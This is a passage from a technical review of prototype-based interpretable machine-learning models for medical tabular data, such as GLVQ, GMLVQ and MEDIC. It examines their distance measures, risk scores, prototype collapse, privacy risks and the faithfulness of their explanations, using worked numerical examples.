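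A wide table makes similar patients harder to identify mainly when most of its columns are irrelevant. Suppose one patient has the same true gene levels as a new patient, another differs by 2 units in ten genes, and every measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the table contains only those ten genes, the calculated chance that the matching patient looks closer to the new patient than the other one does is about 97%. Adding 1,990 genes that contain only noise lowers the chance to 60%. But if the other patient instead differs by half a unit in all 2,000 genes, the chance is above 99%. A model can reduce the problem of irrelevant columns by learning which ones to ignore.

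### Generalized learning vector quantization

Learning vector quantization assigns a patient the class of the nearest prototype. For a training patient whose class is known, let *d*_same be the distance to the nearest prototype of that class and *d*_other the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The prediction is correct when *d*_same is smaller than *d*_other.

Counting mistakes gives training no slope to follow, for the same reason that strict bins do not. The difference *d*_same − *d*_other changes smoothly, but training can make it ever more negative by pushing the wrong prototype further and further away. LVQ2.1, an early variant, has this flaw. Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, divided the difference by the sum:

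μ = (*d*_same − *d*_other) / (*d*_same + *d*_other)

This relative distance lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the prediction is right. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) minimizes the sum of *f*(μ) over all training patients, where *f* is an increasing function. An S-shaped *f* concentrates learning on patients near the border between classes.

The slope of μ is 2*d*_other / (*d*_same + *d*_other)² with respect to *d*_same, and −2*d*_same / (*d*_same + *d*_other)² with respect to *d*_other. Each training step therefore pulls the nearest correct prototype towards the patient and pushes the nearest wrong one away. If their squared distances from the patient are 1 and 4, the correct prototype is 1 unit away and the wrong one is 2 units away. The pull is then proportional to 4 × 1 and the push to 1 × 2, so the pull is twice as strong, which keeps the prototypes near the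 data. In LVQ2.1, the push would be twice as strong as the pull.

In a test on printed Chinese characters, Sato and Yamada reduced the error rate from 0.11% with LVQ2.1 to 0.05% with GLVQ. Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020) warn in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* that when an outcome is rare, patients from the large class may still repel the small class's prototype so often that it ends up far from the data.

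### Learning which features matter

GLVQ still gives every rescaled feature the same weight. An extension called GRLVQ learns one weight per feature. Biehl, Hammer and Schneider (2006), in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, went further and added weights for pairs of features. Their method, generalized matrix learning vector quantization (GMLVQ), uses the distance

*d*(*x*, *w*) = (*x* − *w*)ᵀ Λ (*x* − *w*), where Λ = ΩᵀΩ.

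The relevance matrix Λ has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries weight the squared differences, and its other entries weight the products of two features' differences. Training adjusts Ω rather than Λ so that the distance, which is the squared length of Ω(*x* − *w*), can't be negative. It minimizes the same loss function as GLVQ and rescales Λ so that its diagonal sums to 1.

A diagonal entry of 0.8 means that the corresponding feature has 80% of the total weight. This interpretation is valid only if the features are on the same scale, so researchers usually convert them to z-scores first.

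In an invented model with three standardised features, a patient has the values (0, 0, 0). The prototype for illness is at (2, 0, 1) and the one for health is at (0, 1.5, 1). The unweighted squared distances are 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 and 0 + 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, so the model predicts that the patient is well. If the patient is in fact ill, μ is (5 − 3.25)/8.25, or 0.21.

Now suppose that GMLVQ learns diagonal weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with zeros elsewhere:

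| Feature | Weight | Distance to "ill" | Distance to "well" | "Well" minus "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | +1.4 |

The prediction changes to "ill", and μ falls to −0.58. The last column gives each feature's exact contribution to the decision. Feature 2 favours illness by 1.8, feature 1 favours health by 0.4, and feature 3 makes no difference. These contributions resemble SHAP's feature attributions, but they come directly from the model's own arithmetic. Features 1 and 3 have the same weight, but only feature 1 affects this decision, so a feature's relevance is not the same as its effect on one patient.

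Off-diagonal weights make it less clear how much each feature contributes. If Λ has 0.05 in the two entries that link features 1 and 3, the distance to the illness prototype increases by 2 × 0.05 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, while the distance to the health prototype stays the same, so the gap shrinks to 1.2. The 0.2 reduction comes from features 1 and 3 together, and the model has no rule for dividing it between them. Assigning half to each gives contributions of −0.5, +1.8 and −0.1, but the equal split is a convention. With 30 features, there are 435 such pairs.

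### How far to trust a relevance matrix

A feature can be informative even if its relevance is low, because when two features carry similar information, the trained model may rely on only one of them. Lövdal and Biehl (2024), in *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, showed this on 569 breast samples with 30 cell measurements. They trained GMLVQ, removed the combination of features that it relied on most, and trained it again. Two features that had seemed irrelevant in the first model were the most important in the second, and the two models had almost the same balanced accuracy. A doctor who saw only the first model could wrongly conclude that those two measurements are unrelated to cancer.

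Lövdal and Biehl also note that, with two classes, training usually leaves Λ dominated by a single direction. In effect, GMLVQ then reduces each patient to one weighted sum of the features and compares these sums. This simplifies the model but discards whatever the other directions could contribute. In *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010) describe a tendency to oversimplify during training and propose a penalty to limit it.

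With one prototype per class and one shared matrix, the border between two classes is always flat, meaning a line with two features or a plane with three. The border can bend if there are more prototypes or if each prototype has its own matrix. Separate matrices allow albumin to matter more near one prototype than near another, but the reader has several relevance matrices to interpret.

Generalized tangent learning vector quantization (GTLVQ) replaces each prototype point with a learned line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface, written *w* + *W*θ, where the columns of *W* are directions and θ sets how far to move along them. The tangent distance is the distance from the patient to the nearest point on that surface, so differences along the learned directions do not add to it.

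Ghosh and colleagues changed the distance measure for another reason, to handle missing values. They measure the angle between a patient and a prototype using only the features recorded for that patient, so they don't have to fill in results for tests the patient never had. But the angle stays the same if every z-score doubles, so a mildly abnormal patient and a severely abnormal one can look identical.

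### Comparing embeddings in MEDIC

MEDIC does not compare the original features. After its masks have divided the patient's record into parts, it compares the parts in a latent space:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each part into an embedding. All parts go through the same encoder. Karolczak and Stefanowski tried embeddings of between 2 and 16 numbers.
2. MEDIC measures the distance from every part to every prototype, which gives a table with one row per part and one column per prototype.
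3. For each prototype, MEDIC keeps only the distance to the closest part. Karolczak and Stefanowski call this max-pooling because it selects the most similar part, but it takes the smallest distance.
4. A linear layer multiplies the remaining distances by learned weights and adds them up for each class. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

For example, a patient with three parts and a model with two prototypes might give these distances:

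| | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Part 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Part 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Smallest distance | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose the weights for death are −2 for prototype A and +1 for B, and the weights for survival are +1 for A and −2 for B. Death then scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 and survival scores 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which gives a 57% probability of death. Because the inputs are distances, a negative weight means that being close to a prototype supports the class. MEDIC's explanations show similarities such as 0.864 instead of distances, but Karolczak and Stefanowski give no formula for converting one into the other, so a reader can't use the published similarities to check the linear layer's prediction.

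The encoder makes the comparison more flexible. It can learn that two abnormalities matter only in combination, or place very low and very high potassium values close together. A single GMLVQ prototype can do neither very well. Results on images suggest that a more flexible distance can help even without an encoder. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 87.4% to 95.9% by replacing the ordinary distance in their model with the tangent distance.

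However, a latent distance cannot be divided exactly into contributions from each laboratory value, because the encoder mixes the conditions in a part before MEDIC measures the distance. To find out which condition brought a part close to a prototype, a doctor would need a post-hoc tool, and avoiding such tools is one of the main arguments for prototype models. Saralajew and colleagues argue that calling such networks interpretable is misleading and that "partially interpretable" is the best description, because only the final step can be inspected.

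The shared encoder receives a list of zeros and ones with no record of which mask produced it. If a patient meets none of the conditions selected by two different masks, both parts are all zeros and get the same embedding. MEDIC can also match a prototype with a part that covers different features, as long as their embeddings are close. The section on faithfulness examines this gap between latent and visible similarity.

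### From distances to a class

Different readouts, or rules for combining distances, can give different predictions for the same patient. If a patient is at distance 1 from a prototype for illness and at distances 1.2 and 1.3 from two prototypes for health, a readout that uses only the nearest prototype predicts illness, while one that adds up the similarities to each class's prototypes can predict health.

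GLVQ and its variants use the nearest prototype, so they would predict illness. This is the easiest rule to explain, but it ignores the two healthy prototypes that are almost as close. A majority vote among the three nearest prototypes would predict health. ProtoGate uses such a vote among training patients. A vote is also easy to explain, but it gives a distant neighbour the same weight as a close one.

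Linear weights can produce either answer. With *s* = exp(−*d*²), where *d* is now the ordinary distance, the similarities are 0.37 for the illness prototype and 0.24 and 0.18 for the two health prototypes. If every weight is 1, health scores 0.42 and illness 0.37, so the prediction is health. Giving the illness prototype a weight of 1.5 raises its score to 0.55 and changes the prediction to illness. Training can set the weights to fit the data best, which helps accuracy, but the closest prototype may no longer determine the prediction.

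Saralajew and colleagues found an example of this in PIP-Net, a prototype network for images. The network classified a photograph of a fish crow as a raven. The most similar prototype, a patch of feathers, correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar prototype for a hooked beak had a larger weight. In a medical model, listing prototypes by similarity could mislead a doctor in the same way. Ordering them by weight times similarity would show which ones affected the prediction most.

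Negative weights are harder to explain. In ProtoPNet, a negative weight means that resembling a prototype counts against a class. Saralajew and colleagues instead let the absence of a pattern count as evidence. For each class and prototype, their model learns a number *r* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the class requires the pattern, and calculates

agreement = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*),

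where *s* is the similarity. If *s* is only 0.2, a class that requires the pattern (*r* = 0.9) gets an agreement of 0.26, and a class that requires its absence (*r* = 0.1) gets 0.74. The class score is a weighted average of these agreements, with positive weights that sum to 1. Doctors reason in a similar way when they take the absence of fever as evidence against an infection.

On a dataset of bird photographs, this model's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 28.6% when Saralajew and colleagues let it use only evidence from patterns that were present. They conclude that negative evidence accounts for the model's advantage over PIP-Net. However, PIP-Net reached 84.3% without any negative evidence, and its positive weights, unlike those of this model, do not have to sum to 1. The large drop therefore shows only that a model with tightly constrained weights needs negative evidence.

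### ProtoPal's risk score

Doctors often want a risk as well as a class. Rana, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare*, built a tool called ProtoPal that calculates one from the distances to GTLVQ prototypes. ProtoPal draws the smallest sphere around the patient that contains at least one diseased and one healthy prototype. The risk is

risk = (sum of 1/*m* over the diseased prototypes in the sphere) / (sum of 1/*m* over all prototypes in the sphere),

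where *m* is the distance from the patient to a prototype. If the diseased prototypes are at distances 1 and 2 and a healthy one is at 2.5, the sphere has a radius of 2.5. The diseased prototypes contribute 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the healthy one contributes 0.4, so the risk is 1.5/1.9, or 0.79.

This score can be read as a 79% chance of disease only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 79 of every 100 patients with this score have or develop the disease. The formula does not ensure this, because it doesn't account for how common the disease is and the score depends on choices unrelated to the patient. For example, adding a second diseased prototype at distance 1 would raise the score to 0.86, and squaring the distances would raise it to 0.89.

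The score can also jump. If the healthy prototype is at 2.01 instead of 2.5, the score is 0.75, but at 1.99 the sphere no longer reaches the second diseased prototype and the score drops to 0.67. A tiny change in a laboratory result could therefore lower the displayed risk by eight percentage points.

Rana and colleagues evaluated the scores with AUROC, which depends only on their order. Squaring every score, for example, would change 0.79 to 0.62 but leave the AUROC unchanged. But ProtoPal displays its scores as percentages, such as a 91.4% risk of type 2 diabetes for one artificial example, and users will probably read them as probabilities.

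The model's scores can then be calibrated with Platt scaling, a common method that fits an S-shaped curve to convert scores into probabilities that better match observed frequencies. This works best when the curve is fitted on patients who were not in the model's training data. The curve corrects the percentages without changing how patients rank by predicted risk, but it may need refitting at a hospital where the disease is more or less common.

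### Refusing to classify

A patient at distances 101 and 102 from two diseased prototypes and 102.5 from a healthy one would get a ProtoPal risk of 0.67. This patient resembles none of the prototypes, and the score mostly reflects that two of the three are diseased. It would be safer to leave this patient unclassified and refer the case to a doctor.

A reject option is a rule that withholds a prediction when the model's certainty is below a threshold. Sato and Yamada used the relative distance μ as the measure of certainty. When they rejected the 0.08% of characters that were almost equally close to two classes, their model classified all the others correctly.

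*Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) describes three measures of certainty. Let *d*₁ be the squared distance from the patient to the nearest prototype, and *d*₂ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of a different class. The first measure, relative similarity, is (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/(*d*₂ + *d*₁). The second estimates how far the patient is from the border between the classes, and equals (*d*₂ − *d*₁) divided by twice the squared distance between the two prototypes. The third is a probability from a curve like the one in Platt scaling.

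None of these directly tests whether a patient is far from every prototype. Suppose two prototypes are 3 units apart. One patient lies between them, at distances of 1 and 2. Another lies beyond the first prototype, at distances of 3 and 6. The relative similarity is 0.6 for both patients (3/5 and 27/45). The border measure is 0.17 for the first patient and 1.5 for the second, so the prediction for the more unusual patient appears more certain. Relative similarity approaches zero at very large distances, but a separate limit on the distance to the nearest prototype would identify unusual patients at shorter distances.

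Networks that use similarities such as exp(−*d*) have some protection against confident predictions for patients unlike any prototype. All the similarities for such a patient approach zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability if the readout has no other terms. MEDIC lacks this protection because its linear layer receives distances, which grow as a patient becomes less similar to the prototypes. Its bins can also hide unusual patients, because a dangerously low albumin falls in the same bin as a normal 3.6.

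A refusal is more useful if the doctor knows the reason for it. Artelt and colleagues explain refusals with counterfactuals, which are small changes to the patient's values that would lead the model to accept the case. Their method minimizes the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, because this tends to alter only a few of them. For relative similarity, it solves one optimization problem per prototype and keeps the smallest change.

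In the earlier three-feature example, the unweighted distances of 5 and 3.25 give a relative similarity of 0.21. With a threshold of 0.3, the model would not classify the patient. Raising feature 2 by about 0.19 standard deviations would be enough for it to predict "well". A doctor could conclude that the case is borderline and that repeating the test for feature 2 might settle it. But the method does not check whether the changed values are medically plausible, so it could produce a combination of results that no real patient would have.

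## Learning the prototypes and tying them to real patients

If a model is trained only for accuracy, its prototypes can end up anywhere in latent space that lowers the error, including places where no patient lies. A doctor can learn from the prototypes only if they lie close to real patients, cover different kinds of case, and are few enough to read. Designers pursue these aims by adding terms to the training error and by using projection, which replaces each learned prototype with the nearest real case or part of a case.

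### Pulling prototypes and patients together

Li and colleagues added two penalties on distance. For *m* prototypes *p*ⱼ and *n* training cases with embeddings *z*ᵢ, they are

*R*₁ = (1/*m*) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖*p*ⱼ − *z*ᵢ‖²

*R*₂ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*z*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ‖²

*R*₁ is the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest case, and *R*₂ is the average squared distance from a case to its nearest prototype. The full training error is

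*E* + λ*R* + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂,

where *E* is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability, and *R* measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the inputs. On handwritten digits, all three λ values were 0.05.

Suppose three patients have embeddings at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and the two prototypes are at 0.5 and 0.6. *R*₁ is 0.21 because both prototypes are near a patient, but *R*₂ is 29.6 because the patient at 10 has no prototype nearby. Moving the second prototype to 10 lowers *R*₁ to 0.13 and *R*₂ to 0.17. Minimizing *R*₁ therefore keeps each prototype close to a real patient, and minimizing *R*₂ spreads the prototypes out so that each patient has one nearby.

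Li and colleagues saw the same effects on pictures of cars. Without *R*₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without *R*₂, some prototypes resembled each other and the set missed parts of the data.

ProtoPNet assigns every prototype to a class, with ten for each bird species. Chen and colleagues replaced *R*₁ and *R*₂ with a cluster cost and a separation cost:

Clst = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (smallest squared distance from any patch of image *i* to a prototype of its own class)

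Sep = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ (smallest squared distance from any patch of image *i* to a prototype of another class)

The cluster cost pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class, and the separation cost pushes it away from prototypes of other classes. In medical tabular data, the separation cost would discourage a prototype for death that also fits many survivors, such as "over 70".

Neither loss term makes a prototype equal to a real patch, so ProtoPNet needs a separate projection step. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) explains that gradient descent cannot keep every prototype equal to a real patch while it adjusts the network, so training alternates between gradient descent and projection. According to *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which describes a network that detects signs of epilepsy in brain recordings, projection gives people a real example to look at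 and stops prototypes from drifting into regions with no data.

### MEDIC's three training stages

MEDIC's training error has three terms:

cross-entropy + λ_sparsity × (average |*M*ᵢⱼ|) − λ_diversity × (average ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ‖ over all pairs of prototypes)

The sparsity term is the mask penalty from the section on parts, and it keeps the parts short. The diversity term rewards distance between prototypes. MEDIC has no counterpart to *R*₁ or *R*₂, so the training error does not directly keep prototypes near patients. That happens only in the last of three stages, which Karolczak and Stefanowski describe as follows.

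1. Soft bins and free prototypes. The prototypes start at random positions, and the whole network trains together, including the bins and masks.
2. Hard bins and binary masks. Once the training error stops improving, MEDIC fixes the bin borders and rounds the mask weights to 0 or 1. The rest of the network then adjusts to the new inputs.
3. Replacement. MEDIC encodes the parts of real training patients and replaces each prototype with the nearest one. It then freezes the prototypes and retrains only the last layer.

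Retraining only the last layer also keeps the explanation valid. If the encoder kept changing, the real part would get a new embedding and the stored prototype would no longer match it. *Predict and Interpret Health Risk Using EHR through Typical Patients* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in a network for hospital records with repeated visits. The network moves each prototype to the nearest patient after every pass through the training data.

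### Why replacement lowers accuracy

The last layer learns its weights for the old prototypes, so moving them changes the model's predictions. Suppose a prototype for death is at 2 on a line, one for survival is at 6, and the model predicts the outcome of the nearer one. The border is at 4, so the model predicts death for a patient at 3.8. If the nearest part of a real patient's data to the death prototype is at 1, replacing the prototype with it moves the border to 3.5, and the prediction for the patient at 3.8 changes to survival.

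Retraining can move the border back to 4 by multiplying the distance to the survival prototype by 1.5, since 1.5 × 2 equals 3, the distance to the death prototype. But the model then predicts death for a patient at 20, far beyond the survival prototype, because 1.5 × 14 = 21 is more than 19, the patient's distance to the death prototype. With only the last layer free to change, MEDIC can limit the damage but may not be able to undo it.

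Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the correct class is far enough ahead. The required lead is

2*m*′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where *m*′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must exceed 13.9. Softmax turns that lead into odds of about a million to one. A prediction made with 90% confidence therefore gets no guarantee. The theorem also depends on ProtoPNet's similarity formula, so it does not cover MEDIC.

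In practice, projection does seem to reduce accuracy somewhat. *ProtoSolo* (2025) reports that ProtoPNet and a newer image network both classified more accurately when trained without it. Karolczak and Stefanowski expected accuracy to fall without retraining, but they do not report MEDIC's accuracy before and after replacement, so we don't know how large the loss is on medical tabular data.

### Fourteen parts out of 52

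After replacement, many of MEDIC's prototypes were copies of each other.

| Dataset | Classes | Prototypes allowed | Distinct parts | Share distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 3 | 52 | 14 | 27% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 2 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Diabetes | 2 | 44 | 8 | 18% |

(The published cirrhosis list prints the same part twice, so the true number may be 13.)

Exact copies of a prototype do not harm the prediction. Identical parts have identical embeddings, so a patient is equally far from both copies, and one prototype with their combined weight would give the same result. The explanation should show that combined weight, or a part with many copies will look less important than it is.

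Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest that MEDIC regularizes itself, reusing a prototype when it finds no further meaningful pattern. The low counts could also be a sign of prototype collapse, a known failure in which many prototypes converge on the same point and leave useful patterns unrepresented.

There are good reasons to suspect collapse. In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, Ming and Qu (2019) often got similar or duplicate prototypes when they allowed more than two or three per class, and MEDIC's settings allowed between 17 and 22. Collapse can be far more severe than in MEDIC. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) found that DINO, a model that learns from unlabelled images, had only 908 distinct prototypes out of 60,000. They blame training the encoder and prototypes together on the same error, which MEDIC also does. The collapse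 disappeared when they trained the two separately.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute prototype collapse to the cross-entropy loss itself. Late in training, the loss pulls the embeddings of each class towards a single average, and the prototypes move with them. The paper argues that a penalty for similarity may be too weak to prevent this. Complete collapse would leave about one distinct prototype per class, so MEDIC's 8 to 14 distinct parts suggest partial collapse at most.

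MEDIC's diversity term is also poorly suited to preventing duplicates, because it rewards the average distance. Suppose four prototypes must lie between 0 and 10 on a line. Spacing them evenly gives an average distance of 5.6, but putting two at 0 and two at 10 gives 6.7, so the term prefers two pairs of duplicates. This effect is weaker in a space with more dimensions, but with 52 prototypes there are 1,326 pairs, and one duplicate pair hardly changes the average. Ming and Qu instead penalize only pairs that are too close:

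Σ max(0, *d*_min − ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ‖)²

With a minimum distance of 2, this penalty is 8 for the two pairs of duplicates and zero for the even spacing.

Some of the copying may have a less worrying cause. MEDIC's real parts are short lists of conditions, so only a limited number are available. Two prototypes at 1.0 and 1.4 will both move to 1.2 if that is the nearest real part. They would have differed during training and become identical only at replacement.

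Which explanation is right can't be determined from the number of distinct parts. Two possible tests are counting near-duplicates just before replacement and retraining MEDIC with Ming and Qu's penalty. If accuracy stayed the same after retraining, the missing prototypes were probably unnecessary, and if it rose, collapse had removed something useful. The closest existing evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who removed two penalties that keep prototypes apart. AUROC fell by only 0.005 or 0.006 on each of three hospital datasets, so collapse may harm the explanations more than the predictions.

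Two parts can also be nearly identical. All three conditions in MEDIC's shortest cirrhosis part appear again in four longer parts. For images, *OPAL* (2026) scores this redundancy from 0, when a class's prototypes all respond most strongly to different places, to 1, when they all respond most strongly to the same place. A score for tables could measure how many conditions the parts share.

### Patients who get no prototype

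Averages such as *R*₂ give little weight to small groups. Suppose five of 500 patients have a rare form of a disease and lie at a squared distance of 4 from the nearest prototype. They add only 0.04 to *R*₂. Moving a prototype to them would remove that 0.04, but if it increased the other 495 patients' squared distances by an average of 0.05, *R*₂ would rise overall, so training would leave the rare patients without a prototype.

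ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, so even a rare outcome has some, but a rare subgroup within an outcome may have none. MEDIC does not reserve prototypes for each class. In its cirrhosis data, the smallest class has only 19 patients, compared with 125 and 168 in the others, and the training error does not ensure that any prototype resembles those 19. Some of the sickest patients may also lack a close match, because MEDIC has no parts for very low albumin or high bilirubin.

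Yu and colleagues chose their prototypes without using the outcome, because patients with the same subtype of a disease can have different outcomes. They grouped patients by their embeddings and took the patient nearest the centre of each group as a prototype. This can find such subtypes, but a small group may still be absorbed into a larger one. A hospital could check for this by comparing the average distance to the nearest prototype across age groups, sexes and diagnoses.

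### Real patients and synthetic ones

A doctor can look up a real patient's record and judge whether the comparison makes sense. But one patient's outcome can be a poor guide to the group. Yu and colleagues published a table of six typical patients from a kidney-failure dataset and another of statistics for the patients most similar to each. The tables seem to be in different orders, but age and sex suggest which rows match. If those matches are right, the typical patient for the oldest group is a 79-year-old man who survived, although 76% of the group died. A doctor who saw only his record could badly underestimate the risk, so the display should include the group's death rate.

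Showing real records also threatens privacy. In a membership-inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. This matters in medicine because being in a cirrhosis dataset reveals that a person has cirrhosis. When a prototype is a complete patient record, anyone who recognizes the patient learns this without an attack. In a linkage attack, someone identifies the patient by matching the displayed details with another source. The six kidney patients' ages, for example, are given to two decimal places, which narrows a birth date to about four days if the date of the record is known.

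Karolczak and Stefanowski warn about both attacks in *Overlooked and Underutilized*. Other work suggests the danger is real, although little of it concerns prototype networks for medical tabular data. *SoK* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes algorithms that reconstruct part of a training set from explanations that show influential training examples. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership inference succeeded more often on decision trees, and on simple models that imitate a black box, than on the black boxes themselves.

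Post-hoc explanations can leak information too. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that feature attributions computed by tracing a prediction back through the network can reveal a significant amount about individual training cases. A real-patient prototype directly shows that the patient was in the training data, which an attacker would have to infer from attributions.

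The risk also depends on the type of prototype. A MEDIC part with three broad conditions may fit dozens of patients, but a part with nine conditions may fit only one patient. A hospital could publish only parts that match at least, say, ten patients. ProtoGate exposes more people because it keeps its training patients' data to compare with new patients.

Synthetic prototypes don't show any real patient's record. The prototypes in learning vector quantization are usually synthetic already, and doctors can still read them. MEDIC can't simply leave its prototypes synthetic, because it has no decoder to turn them into readable conditions. Synthetic prototypes may also contain combinations of values that no real patient would have.

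A synthetic prototype can still compromise patients' privacy. If training patients lie closer to it than other people do, an attacker can use the distance to guess whether someone was in the training data. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this attack on image prototypes with noise added for privacy.

Differential privacy adds randomness to training to guarantee that including or excluding any one patient changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Karolczak and Stefanowski call for synthetic prototypes with this guarantee, and researchers have begun to develop private prototypes, as in *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning* (2024).

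This protection makes it harder to represent rare subgroups. With an ε of 0.1, adding five patients to the data can change the probability of any set of prototypes by a factor of at most *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. A prototype that describes those five is therefore almost as unlikely to appear as it would be without their data.

### Different prototypes from the same data

Training starts from random numbers, so a different seed can lead to different prototypes. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on part-based prototype models, 42 of them about images, and lists this inconsistency among the models' practical problems. Karolczak and Stefanowski do not report how much MEDIC's parts vary between seeds. Small medical tables probably make the problem worse, because leaving out a few patients can change which real part is nearest to a prototype.

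Two training runs can produce equally accurate models that give a doctor different reasons for the same prediction. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but a part that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the disease. Researchers could repeat training with different seeds and data splits and report how often each part appears. For example, if two runs produce 14 parts each and share 7, a third of the 21 distinct parts appear in both.

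### Editing by clinicians

Doctors can correct prototypes that they can read. Ming and Qu let experts revise the prototypes or specify their own, and the revised models performed about as well as the originals. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) makes such changes faster by computing many ProtoPNets of similar accuracy in advance. When a user rejects a prototype, its tool either finds a model without that prototype in seconds or reports that removing it would lower accuracy. The tool was also useful on images of skin lesions.

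Editing often takes several rounds because a network can replace one bad prototype with another. In *But that's not why* (2022), researchers repeatedly removed prototypes that showed the background of a photograph instead of the object. The first round produced between 38 and 77 new background prototypes. Eliminating them took five rounds and reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

Deleting a flawed prototype may not remove the flaw from the model. For example, a doctor might reject a MEDIC part because it includes the number of days since registration, which reveals the outcome. But four other parts include the same feature, and it also influenced the encoder during training. The safe correction is to delete the feature from the data and retrain the whole network.

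Doctors' edits can also make a model worse. Elhadri and colleagues note that accuracy may fall when useful patterns do not match human intuition, and that malicious feedback could corrupt a model. Every edited model therefore needs a new test on patients whose data were not used in the editing.

### When patients or laboratory methods change

A prototype reflects the patients and laboratory methods of the period when it was learned. If a laboratory adopts a new albumin test that gives results 0.2 g/dL lower, a patient whose result would have been 3.85 now gets 3.65 and moves from MEDIC's highest albumin bin to its lowest, with no change in the patient's condition. The stored prototype parts still use the old test's scale.

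Prototype models can give some warning of such drift. If new patients lie further from every prototype than the training patients did, the population has probably changed. This distance check would not reliably catch the new albumin test, because 3.65 is an ordinary value and may bring some patients closer to a prototype. A hospital should also track the share of patients in each bin, which would change suddenly when the new test arrived.

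MEDIC has no method for updating its prototypes, and Karolczak and Stefanowski leave this to future work. They suggest storing old prototypes and reusing them in training, so that a model can learn new patterns without losing earlier ones. New prototypes would change the distances that the last layer receives, so a hospital would have to retrain that layer and test the model again.

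## Whether the prototypes shown match what the network computes

A prototype explanation is faithful only if the similarity the reader sees is the one the network used. Copying a prototype from a real patient's record makes it readable but does not ensure that the explanation is faithful. A doctor comparing two patients' lists of conditions may disagree with a network like MEDIC, which compares their embeddings. Even when they agree, the prototypes shown may not be the ones that determined the prediction.

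MEDIC's published cirrhosis case allows a check, because Karolczak and Stefanowski give the patient's values alongside the five nearest prototypes and their similarity scores.

### The cirrhosis patient, condition by condition

The table compares every condition in the five prototypes with the values of the patient from the first section, who had abdominal fluid, swelling and very low albumin, and for whom MEDIC predicted death. This comparison is an analysis of the published case, not a finding of Karolczak and Stefanowski. It corrects the misprinted alkaline phosphatase limit to 3,668. A dash means the prototype has no condition on that feature.

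| Feature | Patient | 1st (0.864) | 2nd (0.846) | 3rd (0.834) | 4th (0.824) | 5th (0.798) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged liver | Yes | No ✗ | No ✗ | No ✗ | No ✗ | No ✗ |
| Days since registration | 1,217 | < 2,152 ✓ | – | ≥ 2,343 ✗ | ≥ 2,343 ✗ | < 2,152 ✓ |
| Drug code | 1 | 1 ✓ | – | – | 1 ✓ | 1 ✓ |
| Bilirubin | 0.8 | 0.79–3.43 ✓ | – | 0.79–3.43 ✓ | 0.79–3.43 ✓ | 0.79–3.43 ✓ |
| Alkaline phosphatase | 728 | < 3,668 ✓ | – | < 3,668 ✓ | < 3,668 ✓ | < 3,668 ✓ |
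| SGOT | 71 | 80–144 ✗ | – | 80–144 ✗ | 80–144 ✗ | 80–144 ✗ |
| Triglycerides | 125 | ≥ 172 ✗ | – | < 137 ✓ | < 137 ✓ | ≥ 172 ✗ |
| Prothrombin time | 11 | – | – | – | < 10.52 ✗ | < 10.52 ✗ |
| Albumin | 2.27 | – | – | – | ≥ 3.82 ✗ | – |
| Cholesterol | 370 | – | ≥ 667 ✗ | – | – | – |
| Urine copper | 42 | – | ≥ 103.76 ✗ | – | – | – |
| Spider-shaped vessels | No | – | No ✓ | – | – | – |
| Conditions met | | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 8 |

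The patient meets 16 of the 34 conditions. All five prototypes require that the liver not be enlarged, but this patient's is. No patient could match all five, because two require fewer than 2,152 days since registration and two require at least 2,343.

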